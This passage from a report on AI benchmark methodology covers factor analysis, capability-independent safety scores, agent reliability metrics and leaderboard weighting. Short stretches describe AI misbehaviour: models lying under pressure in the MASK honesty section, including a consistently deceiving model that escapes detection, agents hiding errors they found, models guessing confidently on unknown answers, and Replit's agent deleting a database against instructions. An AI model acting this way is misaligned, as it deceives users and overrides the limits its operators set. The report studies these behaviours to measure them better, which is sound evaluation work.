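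Estimating the factors again in every round keeps each configuration from influencing the weights used to predict it. If the researcher fitted the factors once to all 96 configurations, the prediction errors would look too small.

The gain is the average squared error with the index minus that with the factors. Across the four economic benchmarks, the index explained 77.1% of the variation in scores and the three factors explained 80.8%. The average gain was 0.037, so the factors cut the squared error by about a sixth. The gain was 0.026 for GDPval, 0.028 for Terminal-Bench v2.1, 0.056 for τ³-Banking and 0.038 for τ²-Bench, though the interval for τ²-Bench includes zero. Keeping one configuration per base model gave almost the same average, 0.038.

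These figures come from ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks its weights to avoid fitting noise. Another linear method gave a gain of 0.036. But random forests and gradient boosting, which are both built from decision trees, gave −0.23 and −0.18, and with both, the factors did worse than the index on all four benchmarks.

Zhu reasonably gives more weight to the linear methods because they predicted best. The tree methods did worse even when given only the index. A decision tree splits the data on one input at a time, while a linear regression can add inputs together. General ability seems to have been spread across the three factor scores, because the first factor alone explained only 11% of the variation in economic scores. A tree would have had to reconstruct it from fewer than 80 training examples. The reversal is therefore more likely a weakness of trees on small panels than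 evidence that one dimension is enough. Still, the plan did not specify which method to use, so a researcher could have chosen one after seeing the results and reported either answer.

### The other eight benchmarks gained as much

The gain would support a separate economic ability if only the economic benchmarks improved. Zhu ran the same procedure on the other eight benchmarks and found an average gain of 0.048, with seven improving. The difference from the economic benchmarks' 0.037 may be chance, since there are no intervals for the other eight, but there is no sign that the procedure helps economic benchmarks more. The result instead shows that the suite as a whole contains more information than a single average can capture.

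Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) found something similar in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid some, and predicted the hidden scores using different numbers of factors. The error was lowest with two factors, even though a single component explained 78% to 90% of the variance in the parts of the score table with no missing entries. The second factor separated coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web research. Zhu's gains, by contrast, kept growing up to five factors (0.059), so the number of useful dimensions remains uncertain.

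Treating the gain as evidence of distinctness also has a more basic problem. A large gain means that the other benchmarks, combined properly, predict the target well, which makes the target easier to replace. Zhu accepts that whether an economic benchmark adds information the others lack is a separate question. The test also kept the other three economic benchmarks in the suite each time, and kept Terminal-Bench Hard when predicting Terminal-Bench v2.1. Zhu did not try the stricter test of hiding the whole economic group at once.

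### How both answers can be right

The factor test is hard to pass. With 96 models and 12 benchmarks, parallel analysis keeps a second factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds 1.57. Before the date adjustment, the second eigenvalue was 0.91.

To see how much a suite could hide below that bar, suppose four economic benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.90, eight academic ones also correlate with each other at 0.90, and the correlation between the groups is 0.75. The groups really do differ, but the second eigenvalue is only 0.89, so parallel analysis would find one factor. The correlation between the groups would have to fall to about 0.62 to reach 1.57. (Zhu's real groups were less distinct than this, since the economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other.)

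The prediction test can detect smaller effects. It compares two predictions for the same models, so much of the error is common to both and cancels out. Even with 96 models, the test can distinguish a difference of a few hundredths from zero.

Factor tests and prediction tests also detect different things. Suppose a suite has equal numbers of coding and knowledge benchmarks, and a new benchmark depends mostly on coding and a little on knowledge. Separate coding and knowledge factors will predict its scores well, but an average that weights the two equally will predict them poorly. The new benchmark therefore passes a prediction test that uses the average, although it measures nothing new and forms no factor of its own.

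### The same tests on safety benchmarks

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, shows how much a factor test depends on which benchmarks are in the suite. It analysed the answers of 100 open models to more than 34,000 questions from six reasoning and ten safety benchmarks. The method found two main dimensions, reasoning and safety, without being given the benchmarks' labels. Six benchmarks of jailbreaks and harmful requests correlated with the safety dimension at 0.84 to 0.91, ignoring signs, but the bias benchmark BBQ correlated with it at only 0.06, and with reasoning at 0.85. "Refusing harmful requests" would therefore be a more accurate name for the safety dimension. Ai2 says that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions.

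In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. One version of parallel analysis kept all three, and another kept two. The third factor depends mainly on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two benchmarks scored by searching answers for particular strings, so it may reflect the scoring method. Because the suite had no capability benchmarks, the analysis can't show whether any of the factors is separate from capability.

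The two tests can also agree. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined 81 models' answers to 398 prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Some prompts ask for harmful help directly, some embed the request in a longer scenario, and some ask for copyrighted text. Several eigenvalues exceeded the cutoff from random data. The researchers then hid a fifth of the answers and predicted whether the models had passed. The best one-dimensional statistical model had a log-loss of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for one with a separate dimension for each kind of prompt (lower is better).

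Their results also show why the single-index baseline must be strong. Compared with a weaker one-dimensional model, which had an error of 0.470, the gain from extra dimensions would have looked more than three times as large. Much of the remaining gain came from the copyright prompts, where success probably depends on what a model has memorized. Without those prompts, a second dimension reduced the error only from 0.293 to 0.278. Stewart and colleagues say this smaller gain doesn't establish two separate constructs.

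### Applying the two tests to a new safety benchmark

Zhu proposes that benchmark builders run both tests and publish the results. Suppose a team has built a benchmark that measures whether agents admit their mistakes to users. The team would need to run it on about 100 models that already have scores on a broad suite, and record each model's release date.

For the factor test, the team would adjust every benchmark for release date, fit factors that are allowed to correlate, and see which factors the new benchmark loads on. The suite would need to include several other honesty tests in different formats. The team should also report the results without the date adjustment, because if developers all began training for honesty in the same year, the adjustment would remove a real improvement in honesty along with the general trend.

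For the prediction test, the team would hide the new benchmark and predict it from the others, first with a single index and then with several factors re-estimated in each round. It should choose the number of factors and a linear method in advance, and also report results from tree methods. Hiding all the honesty tests together would also help show how much of the new score the capability benchmarks alone can predict.

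Under the protocol, a benchmark that passes both tests counts as adding a construct. This interpretation is too generous, because a group of tests with the same answer format could pass both. A benchmark that passes only the prediction test counts as sharing something with the suite beyond the general index. One that fails both counts as another measure of general progress, but this interpretation can be badly wrong, as two invented benchmarks show.

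| Benchmark | Variation explained by one index | Variation explained by several factors | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another general knowledge test | 85% | 85% | 0 |
| Admitting mistakes | 5% | 5% | 0 |

Neither benchmark shows a gain, so both fail the prediction test. If neither belongs to a factor of its own, both get the same verdict under the protocol. That verdict is right for the knowledge test, but the other benchmark is almost unrelated to general progress, so it either measures something new or is mostly noise. The team should publish both the gain and how much each prediction explains, along with its benchmark's reliability to help rule out noise.

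### When the suite has nothing similar

The prediction test can detect an ability only if other benchmarks in the suite also depend on it. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed every benchmark that correlated with the target at 0.85 or more, their predictions got significantly worse. Removing benchmarks from the same category as the target, such as other mathematics tests, made no detectable difference. Other benchmarks therefore help prediction because their scores correlate with the target's, whatever their category.

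This is a particular problem for safety, where benchmarks with the same label often disagree. Desai and colleagues tested whether two benchmarks with the same label are better modeled with one shared ability or with separate ones. Separate abilities raised AUC, their accuracy measure, by 0.012 for two capability benchmarks and by 0.032 for two safety benchmarks. Adding three more "honesty" tests to a suite might therefore not add any that measure the same thing as a new honesty test.

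Zhu acknowledges that a benchmark for a construct missing from the suite needs an outside criterion. For the benchmark of admitting mistakes, the team could have people review records of the same models at work and count how often each one hid an error it had detected. The team could then check whether the benchmark and capability scores together predict that count better than the capability score alone. The reviewers should not see the benchmark results. The team should also not use the AI grader that marked the benchmark in place of the reviewers, because the grader's errors would then affect both measures and make them appear to agree.

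## Designing safety and reliability scores that do not reward capability

Adjusting a score for capability after the fact takes a large panel and an accurate capability score. Designers can avoid some of that trouble by choosing a formula that gives no credit for capability. The choice matters because two formulas applied to the same answers can produce scores with very different correlations with capability.

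### Two ways to score confidence

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model is 70% confident, it is right 70% of the time. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so a lower score is better.

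A more accurate model can get a better Brier score without being better calibrated. A model that is 60% accurate and states 60% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated. Each right answer scores (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, and each wrong answer scores 0.6², or 0.36, so its average is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.24. A model that is 90% accurate and states 90% confidence on every question is also perfectly calibrated, but it gets a far better score of 0.09 (lower is better).

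Ren and colleagues explain this by splitting the score into two terms. If a(c) is the model's accuracy on questions where its confidence is c,

Brier score = average of (a(c) − c)² + average of a(c) × (1 − a(c))

The first term is calibration error, which is zero for both models. The second, the refinement term, accounts for the full scores of 0.24 and 0.09. A model can lower this term by becoming more accurate or by getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If the 60% model stated 100% confidence in every right answer and 0% in every wrong one, it would score 0.

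Refinement can easily outweigh calibration in the Brier score. A third model that is 90% accurate but assigns 100% confidence to every answer scores 0.10, much better than the 60% model, even though it is overconfident and the 60% model isn't.

Ren and colleagues prefer RMS calibration error to the Brier score because it is much less correlated with accuracy. Across chat models answering MMLU questions, the Brier score, reversed so that higher meant better, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. RMS calibration error, the square root of the Brier score's calibration term, had a correlation of only 20.1%. In image recognition, the correlations were 98.5% for the Brier score and 15.2% for RMS calibration error.

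A model can bring its calibration error to zero by giving its average accuracy as its confidence on every question, but this doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Designers therefore also need a measure of discrimination, such as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. If ties count as half, a model that gives every answer the same confidence scores 0.5 on this measure, regardless of its accuracy.

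### A constant answer that beats real models

A formula can also reward a model for doing nothing. R-Judge, the test of recognizing unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions, reports F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

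Suppose a program answers "unsafe" every time, and a share p of the records really are unsafe. It catches all of them, so its recall is 1. A share p of its verdicts are correct, so its precision is p, and

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

On R-Judge, p is 52.7%, which gives the program its score of 0.690, higher than the five real models that scored between 0.30 and 0.57. The same program would score 0.95 if 90% of the records were unsafe and 0.18 if 10% were. An F1 score therefore means little unless the benchmark also reports this baseline.

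Of the models tested in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, o3-mini was the best at recognizing safe records, labeling 97% of them correctly. But it caught only a little over half of the unsafe ones, so its F1 was 0.702, barely above the score for labeling every record unsafe. Llama-3.1-8B recognized hardly any safe records, yet its published results imply an F1 of about 0.70. A buyer looking only at F1 would think the two models were equally good at the task.

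Balanced accuracy fixes this fault. It averages the share of unsafe records caught and the share of safe records recognized, so a constant answer gets 0.5 whatever the mix of records. But it hardly reduces the link with capability. The rank correlation with MMLU was 0.76 for F1 and 0.71 for balanced accuracy. Both are probably high because spotting danger in a long record takes understanding. The share of safe records recognized is only weakly related to MMLU scores, but a program that always answers "safe" would get a perfect score. Reporting the two shares separately is safer than relying on any one number.

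### Separating lies from mistakes

*The MASK Benchmark* distinguishes lies from honest mistakes by comparing what a model says under pressure with the belief it gave when asked neutrally. It scores the accuracy of that belief separately. An ordinary truthfulness test compares a model's statement with the facts, so it can't distinguish a lie from a mistake.

Suppose a regulator has fined a company, and someone asks a model to write the company's press statement. There are four possible cases.

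| What the model believes | What it writes | Accurate belief? | Honest? | Ordinary truthfulness test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There was a fine | There was a fine | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| There was a fine | There was no fine | Yes | No | Fail |
| There was no fine | There was no fine | No | Yes | Fail |
| There was no fine | There was a fine | No | No | Pass |

The truthfulness test misjudges honesty in the last two cases. It fails a model that sincerely repeats a mistake and passes one that tries to deceive but happens to be right. The honesty column doesn't depend on the facts, so teaching a model more facts can't directly raise its honesty score.

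A score whose formula gives no credit for knowledge can still correlate with capability, because knowledge can affect behaviour. In MASK's results, models trained with more compute tended to be less honest. More capable models may be more willing to follow the instruction to mislead, or better at working out what the person applying pressure wants.

The method also depends on measuring beliefs correctly. A weak model may give different answers to the same question, and a careless scorer would count that as lying. Asking the neutral question several times and setting aside unstable answers would help. But weak models would then have fewer stable beliefs to contradict, which would raise their scores if the score is the share of all questions without a lie. A model that evades every question would also get a perfect score under that rule. Counting lies only among questions where the model has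 a stable belief and makes a clear statement avoids both problems, as long as the designers also report how many questions are left.

Comparing statements with beliefs catches a model that changes its answer between the two settings, but a model that deceives consistently would give the same false answer in both and look honest.

### Guessing when a model does not know

Knowledge tests that count only right answers encourage guessing, because a wrong answer costs no more than saying "I don't know". AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from Artificial Analysis, also reports what the firm calls the hallucination rate:

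hallucination rate = wrong answers / questions not answered correctly

Suppose a model knows the answers to 50 of 100 questions, and its guesses on the others have a 10% chance of being right. If it guesses on all of the other 50, it gets 55 right and 45 wrong, so its accuracy is 55% and its hallucination rate is 100%. If it says it doesn't know those 50 answers, its accuracy falls to 50% and its hallucination rate to zero. A score based on accuracy alone would therefore favour guessing.

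Rates varied widely among leading models in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, November 2026). It had earlier reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, October 2026).

Four models from three developers are too few to estimate a correlation with accuracy. But all four are among the strongest available, so capability seems unlikely to explain a range of 4% to 59%. The two Google models are close together and far from the other two, which suggests that developers' training choices matter more. The effort settings also differ, and extra reasoning might change how readily a model guesses.

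The rate does not have to fall as accuracy rises. A model with 40 right answers, 30 wrong and 30 refusals has a rate of 50%, and so does one with 80 right, 10 wrong and 10 refusals. But the questions the second model fails to answer correctly are probably harder, since it has answered the easier ones. Two models with the same rate may therefore be refusing quite different questions. A fairer comparison would use only questions that both models fail to answer correctly.

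A model with a low rate can still give many wrong answers. A model with 80% accuracy and a rate of 50% gives 10 wrong answers per 100 questions, while one with 40% accuracy and a rate of 20% gives 12. The first is slightly safer for a user who never checks the answers, even though it guesses more often when it doesn't know. The rate is useful for diagnosing a model because it separates guessing from knowledge, but a buyer needs both the rate and the accuracy.

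### Succeeding every time

Two agents can have the same average success rate but differ in how consistent they are across repeated attempts. Suppose each succeeds on 60% of its attempts. The first always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the remaining 40, while the second has an independent 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Researchers distinguish such agents with two measures. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share that it solves on all k.

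An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks scores 60% on both pass@5, which requires at least one success in five attempts, and pass^5, which requires five. An agent with a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt has a pass@5 of 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, and a pass^5 of 0.6⁵, or 8%. The second agent is better for a programmer who can test five drafts and keep one that works, but much worse for an airline whose agent handles refunds unattended, because the outcome of a customer's request depends on luck.

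Pass^k still mixes consistency with accuracy. A random agent with a 90% chance on every task has a pass^5 of 59%, almost the same as the steady agent's 60%. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a different measure, outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds on a share p̂ of its attempts at a task,

consistency on that task = (2p̂ − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over tasks. Always succeeding and always failing both give 1, and succeeding half the time gives 0.

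| Agent | Pass@5 | Pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% success, always on the same tasks | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |
| 60% chance on every task | 99% | 8% | 0.04 |
| 90% chance on every task | Almost 100% | 59% | 0.64 |

The last column shows the scores the agents would get after very many attempts. With only five attempts per task, chance differences between tasks look like steadiness, so the second agent's measured score would average about 0.23.

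Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that an earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave zero to every task on which some attempts succeeded and others failed. An agent that succeeded four times out of five scored 0 on that task, instead of the 0.36 it gets now.

### Twelve measures of agent reliability

Rabanser and colleagues measure agent reliability with twelve metrics, including outcome consistency. They took their approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers care about how a system fails as well as how often. The metrics cover four dimensions: consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety, which here means only that failures do limited damage.

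The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

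Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero where possible. They also had GPT-4o reword each task five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats of the data that tools returned. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked records of the work for broken rules and judged how serious the errors were.

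The metrics are designed to exclude accuracy in several ways. Robustness is the ratio of an agent's accuracy under changed conditions to its normal accuracy, so an agent that drops from 80% to 72% and one that drops from 40% to 36% both score 0.9. According to Princeton's methodology page, the metrics for an agent's actions compare only successful runs with one another. Harm severity is measured only on tasks where the agent broke a rule, which separates how bad violations are from how common they are.

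Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still have a good average.

### How reliability moved as accuracy rose

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years of large gains in accuracy. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

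Calibration improved noticeably in newer agents. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where newer agents estimated their overall failure rate more accurately but were no better at predicting which tasks they would fail. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when instructions were reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the researchers suggest is because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

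In Princeton's table, average accuracy on the two sets of tasks ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. In a linear fit across the 15 agents, reliability rises by about 0.026 for every ten percentage points of accuracy. The two scales aren't comparable, so this small slope doesn't show that reliability improves slowly. For example, eight of the 15 agents already have a perfect score for robustness to tool faults, which leaves that component of reliability little room to rise.

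Outcome consistency is easier to interpret as the chance that two attempts at the same task end differently. With five attempts per task, that chance is 0.625 × (1 − consistency). The most consistent agent scored 0.87, so two of its attempts disagreed about 8% of the time. The least consistent scored 0.55, so its attempts disagreed 28% of the time. Both rates would be a concern in safety-critical uses such as aviation, but the difference between them is large, and Rabanser and colleagues' description of outcome consistency as "low across all models" obscures it.

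In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that progress in reliability can be slower than progress in accuracy without being slow in absolute terms. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in three years. They doubt this will happen, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

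### Whether reliability is distinct from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy. Slow improvement doesn't establish that, because a score could rise only slightly with each gain in accuracy and still rank every agent in the same order as accuracy does. The capability correlation tests the claim directly, and Princeton's table has the numbers needed to calculate it, using accuracy on the same tasks as the measure of capability.

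Across 15 models, the rank correlation between overall reliability and accuracy is 0.88. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.67 to 0.96, but this assumes the models are independent, and they come from only three companies. By the standard Ren and colleagues apply to safety benchmarks, the overall score is closely tied to capability. The individual reliability metrics vary widely in how strongly they correlate with accuracy.

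| Dimension | Metric | How it works | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes | (2p̂ − 1)², averaged over tasks | 0.57 |
| | Types of action | Similarity of the mix of actions across successful runs | 0.07 |
| | Order of actions | Similarity of the sequence across successful runs | 0.19 |
| | Resources | Steadiness of cost, time and number of calls | 0.46 |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with faults / normal accuracy | −0.08 |
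| | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats / normal accuracy | 0.63 |
| | Prompts | Accuracy with reworded tasks / normal accuracy | 0.15 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.85 |
| | Discrimination | How often successes have higher confidence than failures | 0.42 |
| | Brier | 1 − Brier score | 0.90 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.84 |
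| | Harm severity | 1 − average severity when the agent breaks a rule | 0.39 |

With 15 models, chance alone can produce a correlation of up to about 0.51 in either direction, so seven of the twelve are compatible with no relationship, but also with a moderate one.

#### Predictability

The largest problem is the Brier score, which is the only measure in the predictability dimension. Princeton uses it because it covers both calibration and refinement, according to its methodology page, but Ren and colleagues had shown two years earlier that the refinement term ties the score to accuracy. Predictability also varies more than the other two dimensions. It ranges from 0.43 to 0.84, while consistency and robustness each have a range of only 0.15, so an equal-weighted average mostly reflects predictability. Removing predictability lowers the average's correlation with accuracy from 0.88 to about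 0.65.

Replacing the Brier score with calibration error would not help here. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.20 between calibration and accuracy, but for these agents it is 0.85, probably because they are overconfident. If every agent claimed 90% confidence on every task, one with 30% accuracy would have a calibration error of 60 points and one with 80% accuracy an error of 10, so calibration would rank the agents exactly as accuracy does. Rabanser and colleagues found severe overconfidence in all the agents on τ-bench, with modest improvement only in newer Claude models. They also measured confidence differently, by asking agents to state a number after each task, whereas Ren and colleagues used the probabilities that models assigned to possible answers.

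A score whose formula doesn't reward accuracy can still track it closely when all the models have the same tendency. Discrimination is a better candidate for a separate score because its correlation with accuracy is 0.42. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, has a discrimination score of 0.54, which is one of the two lowest and barely better than chance.

Errors in the answer key can also distort calibration. An agent that solves a task and says so with confidence looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks, predictability improved more than any other dimension.

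#### Outcome consistency

Outcome consistency depends on accuracy less obviously. An agent with accuracy a scores lowest when it has the same chance of success on every task, and that lowest score is (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.81 at 95%, so an agent whose accuracy keeps rising must eventually score as more consistent. The paper's appendix describes the metric as adjusted for the largest variation possible at each level of accuracy, but the corrected formula divides by the largest variation possible at any level.

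Rescaling the score would remove this dependence:

adjusted consistency = (score − (2a − 1)²) / (1 − (2a − 1)²)

After many attempts, this adjustment gives a score of 0 to any agent with the same chance of success on every task and 1 to any agent that always solves the same tasks, regardless of accuracy. Applied to Princeton's figures, it raises the correlation with accuracy slightly, from 0.57 to about 0.66. Much of the change comes from the least accurate agent, which succeeded on only 16.7% of attempts. Its consistency score was high, at 0.80, largely because it failed so regularly. The adjustment lowers that score to 0.64.

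The adjustment is rough because the table averages two sets of tasks. The difference between 0.57 and 0.66 could also easily be due to chance. But the formula's floor doesn't seem to explain why more accurate agents were more consistent. They may really be steadier on tasks they can sometimes solve.

#### Safety and robustness

Compliance depends on accuracy because some rules penalize task errors. One of the rules for GAIA forbids stating false information as fact, so a confident wrong answer counts as both a failed task and a safety violation. On τ-bench, refunding the wrong amount can also count as both, and such financial errors were the most common violation. A designer could separate compliance from accuracy by counting only rules that an agent can break while completing the task correctly, such as a requirement to check identity before changing a booking.

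Harm severity avoids this double counting but is noisy for the best agents. The most compliant agent broke a rule on about 1% of tasks, so its severity score of 0.88 is based on very few cases.

Dividing by normal accuracy is a choice to measure robustness by proportional rather than absolute loss. An agent that falls from 80% to 70% scores 0.88, while one that falls from 20% to 10% scores 0.50, though both lost ten points. The researchers also cap the ratio at 1, so when an agent's true accuracy doesn't change, unlucky runs lower its score but lucky runs can't raise it above 1. This affects weak agents most, because the same random error is a larger share of their accuracy. Neither effect seems to have been large for tool faults, where the three least accurate agents all scored 1.00.

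#### Agents with the same accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues argue that two agents with equal accuracy can still fail in very different ways. They are answering the objection that a capable enough agent will be reliable anyway. They agree that an agent that never fails is consistent by definition, but say that current agents are far from that point. In their table, for example, one agent with 50.3% accuracy kept 96% of its performance when the researchers reworded its tasks, while another with 52.8% kept only 76%. Among the three agents with accuracy between 79% and 80%, discrimination ranged from 0.54 to 0.66. The table gives no confidence intervals, and picking out pairs after seeing the results exaggerates such differences, but the differences are large enough to interest someone buying an agent.

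The case for measuring something distinct from general capability is therefore stronger for the individual metrics than for the overall score, but the evidence doesn't yet show that they predict failures in use. Rabanser and colleagues review three known incidents, including one in which Replit's coding agent deleted a company's database against instructions, and argue that their metrics could have given warning of each. But a matching metric is easy to find after an incident, especially with twelve to choose from. A proper test would measure agents before companies deploy them, then check whether those with better reliability scores cause fewer incidents than others with the same accuracy.

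## How composite leaderboards set their weights

A composite leaderboard combines several benchmark scores into one number, so whoever builds it has to decide how much each score counts. Using a plain average is also a decision, because it gives every score the same weight.

Artificial Analysis publishes all the weights for its Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, is a weighted average of nine benchmarks in four categories, with each category counting for 25%.

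| Category | Score | What a model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Carry out tasks from long business projects | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Complete workflows across simulated business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change open-source software well enough for a maintainer to accept it | 15% |
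| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks at the command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Complete research tasks at the command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Answer factual questions correctly | 10% |
| | AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Avoid guessing when it doesn't know | 5% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer very hard expert questions | 10% |

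Most of these scores are percentages, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which rises when a model's work beats other models' work in head-to-head comparisons. Elo ratings have no natural zero or maximum, so Artificial Analysis converts them:

score = (Elo − 500) / 2000, limited to the range from 0 to 1

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest rating, 1812, when version 5 came out. That converts to 0.656, which is worth 9.8 of the 15 available index points.

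The 2000 in this formula acts as a second weight. A lead of 100 Elo points on AA-Briefcase is worth 0.75 index points. If Artificial Analysis divided by 1500 instead, the same lead would be worth 1 point, a third more, although the published weight would still be 15%. The firm says it may change these reference values as models improve.

### What a weight of 5% does

The OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* in 2008 for people who build country rankings. It explains that the weights in a weighted average determine how large a gain on one component offsets a loss on another, whatever their designers intended. In the Intelligence Index, for example, a developer can gain one point either by raising accuracy on AA-Omniscience by 10 percentage points or by cutting the hallucination rate by 20 percentage points.

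GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate is 59% and Gemini 4 Argon's is 4%. That 55-percentage-point difference is worth 55 × 0.05, or 2.75 index points. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on the index in November despite its high rate.

When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 in October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Gemini 4 Argon had 50. Opus 5.5's hallucination rate was 50%, so it earned about 2.5 of the 5 points for non-hallucination. Argon earned 4.8 of those points but was still eight points behind overall. If Opus 5.5 had given a wrong answer to every question it failed to answer correctly, it would have lost another 2.5 points and ended up level with GPT-6.1 Sol.

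Technical choices can move the index just as much. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the AI graders for three benchmarks and updated a fourth. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. The effort setting has a far larger effect. Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum.

A difference of 2.75 points can still decide which model ranks first, because the top three models were only three points apart. But it is too small to move a strong model far down the table, even if that model guesses a lot.

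### Changes since version 4.0

Artificial Analysis changed the category weights three times in 2026 and ended up where it started.

| Version | Date | Agents or knowledge work | Coding | Science | General | Tests dropped or replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 |
| 4.1 | June | 34% | 24% | 24% | 18% | IFBench, τ²-Bench, Terminal-Bench Hard |
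| 4.2 | September | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% | GPQA |
| 4.3 | September | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% | τ³-Banking, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
| 5.0 | October | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | GDPval, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam |

Artificial Analysis's main reasons for the changes include saturation and realism. In June, it removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, because the test no longer separated the leading models. It also favoured agents' work over exam questions to make the evaluation more realistic. VentureBeat noted that the three tests dropped in version 4.0 had long featured in AI companies' marketing.

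The third reason is gaming. Developers can train on public tests, so in September Artificial Analysis raised the weight on tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 40%. That weight has since risen to 60%.

These reasons explain the direction of each change but not its size. GDPval had the largest weight in June, at 20%, but fell to 10% in September and was removed from the index in October. Non-hallucination rose from 4% in June to 5% in September. The announcements don't derive either figure from how much harm false answers cause.

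New versions of an index also change the scores of existing models. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in August, but 51 in September on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index. Raschka, who maintains a gallery of models with their index scores, therefore records the date of every data pull and warns that score differences between versions may reflect the tests as well as the models.

The same caution applies to one of the main findings from version 5, that the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model had grown from 3 points to 12. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed Opus 5.5 by 31 percentage points on HLE-Diamond and 25 on Terminal-Bench-Science. After weighting, those two tests account for 6.9 of the 12 points, and neither was in version 4.3. The gap on the kind of work they test is real, but we can't tell from the two index versions how much it grew.

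Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, launched alongside version 5, avoids some of this. The firm fits it with item response theory, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that models released years apart can be compared on one scale. On its *AI Trends* page, the firm describes the index as an estimate of general capability. It is meant to show how much models have improved, whereas the Intelligence Index reflects what the firm thinks a current model should be good at.

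### Stated weight and actual influence

A published weight doesn't show how much a score affects the ranking. If every model gets 97% on a test, the test can't change any model's position, even if it carries half the weight.

Suppose a composite averages two uncorrelated scores, with standard deviations of 20 and 5 points. Their variances are the squares of those numbers, 400 and 25, so the first score supplies 94% of the composite's variance and the second 6%. To give them equal influence, the designer would have to weight them 20% and 80%, or standardize both scores before averaging.

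Correlations between the scores matter too. With weights w, standard deviations σ and correlations r, the variance of the composite is

variance = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ σᵢ σⱼ rᵢⱼ

and the share that comes from score i is

share of i = wᵢ σᵢ × (correlation of i with the composite) / (standard deviation of the composite)

These shares always add up to 1.

Now suppose a leaderboard averages nine capability tests and one safety test. Each has a weight of 10% and the same standard deviation. The capability tests correlate with one another at 0.7, and the safety test is unrelated to them. With k capability tests that correlate at r, the formula simplifies to

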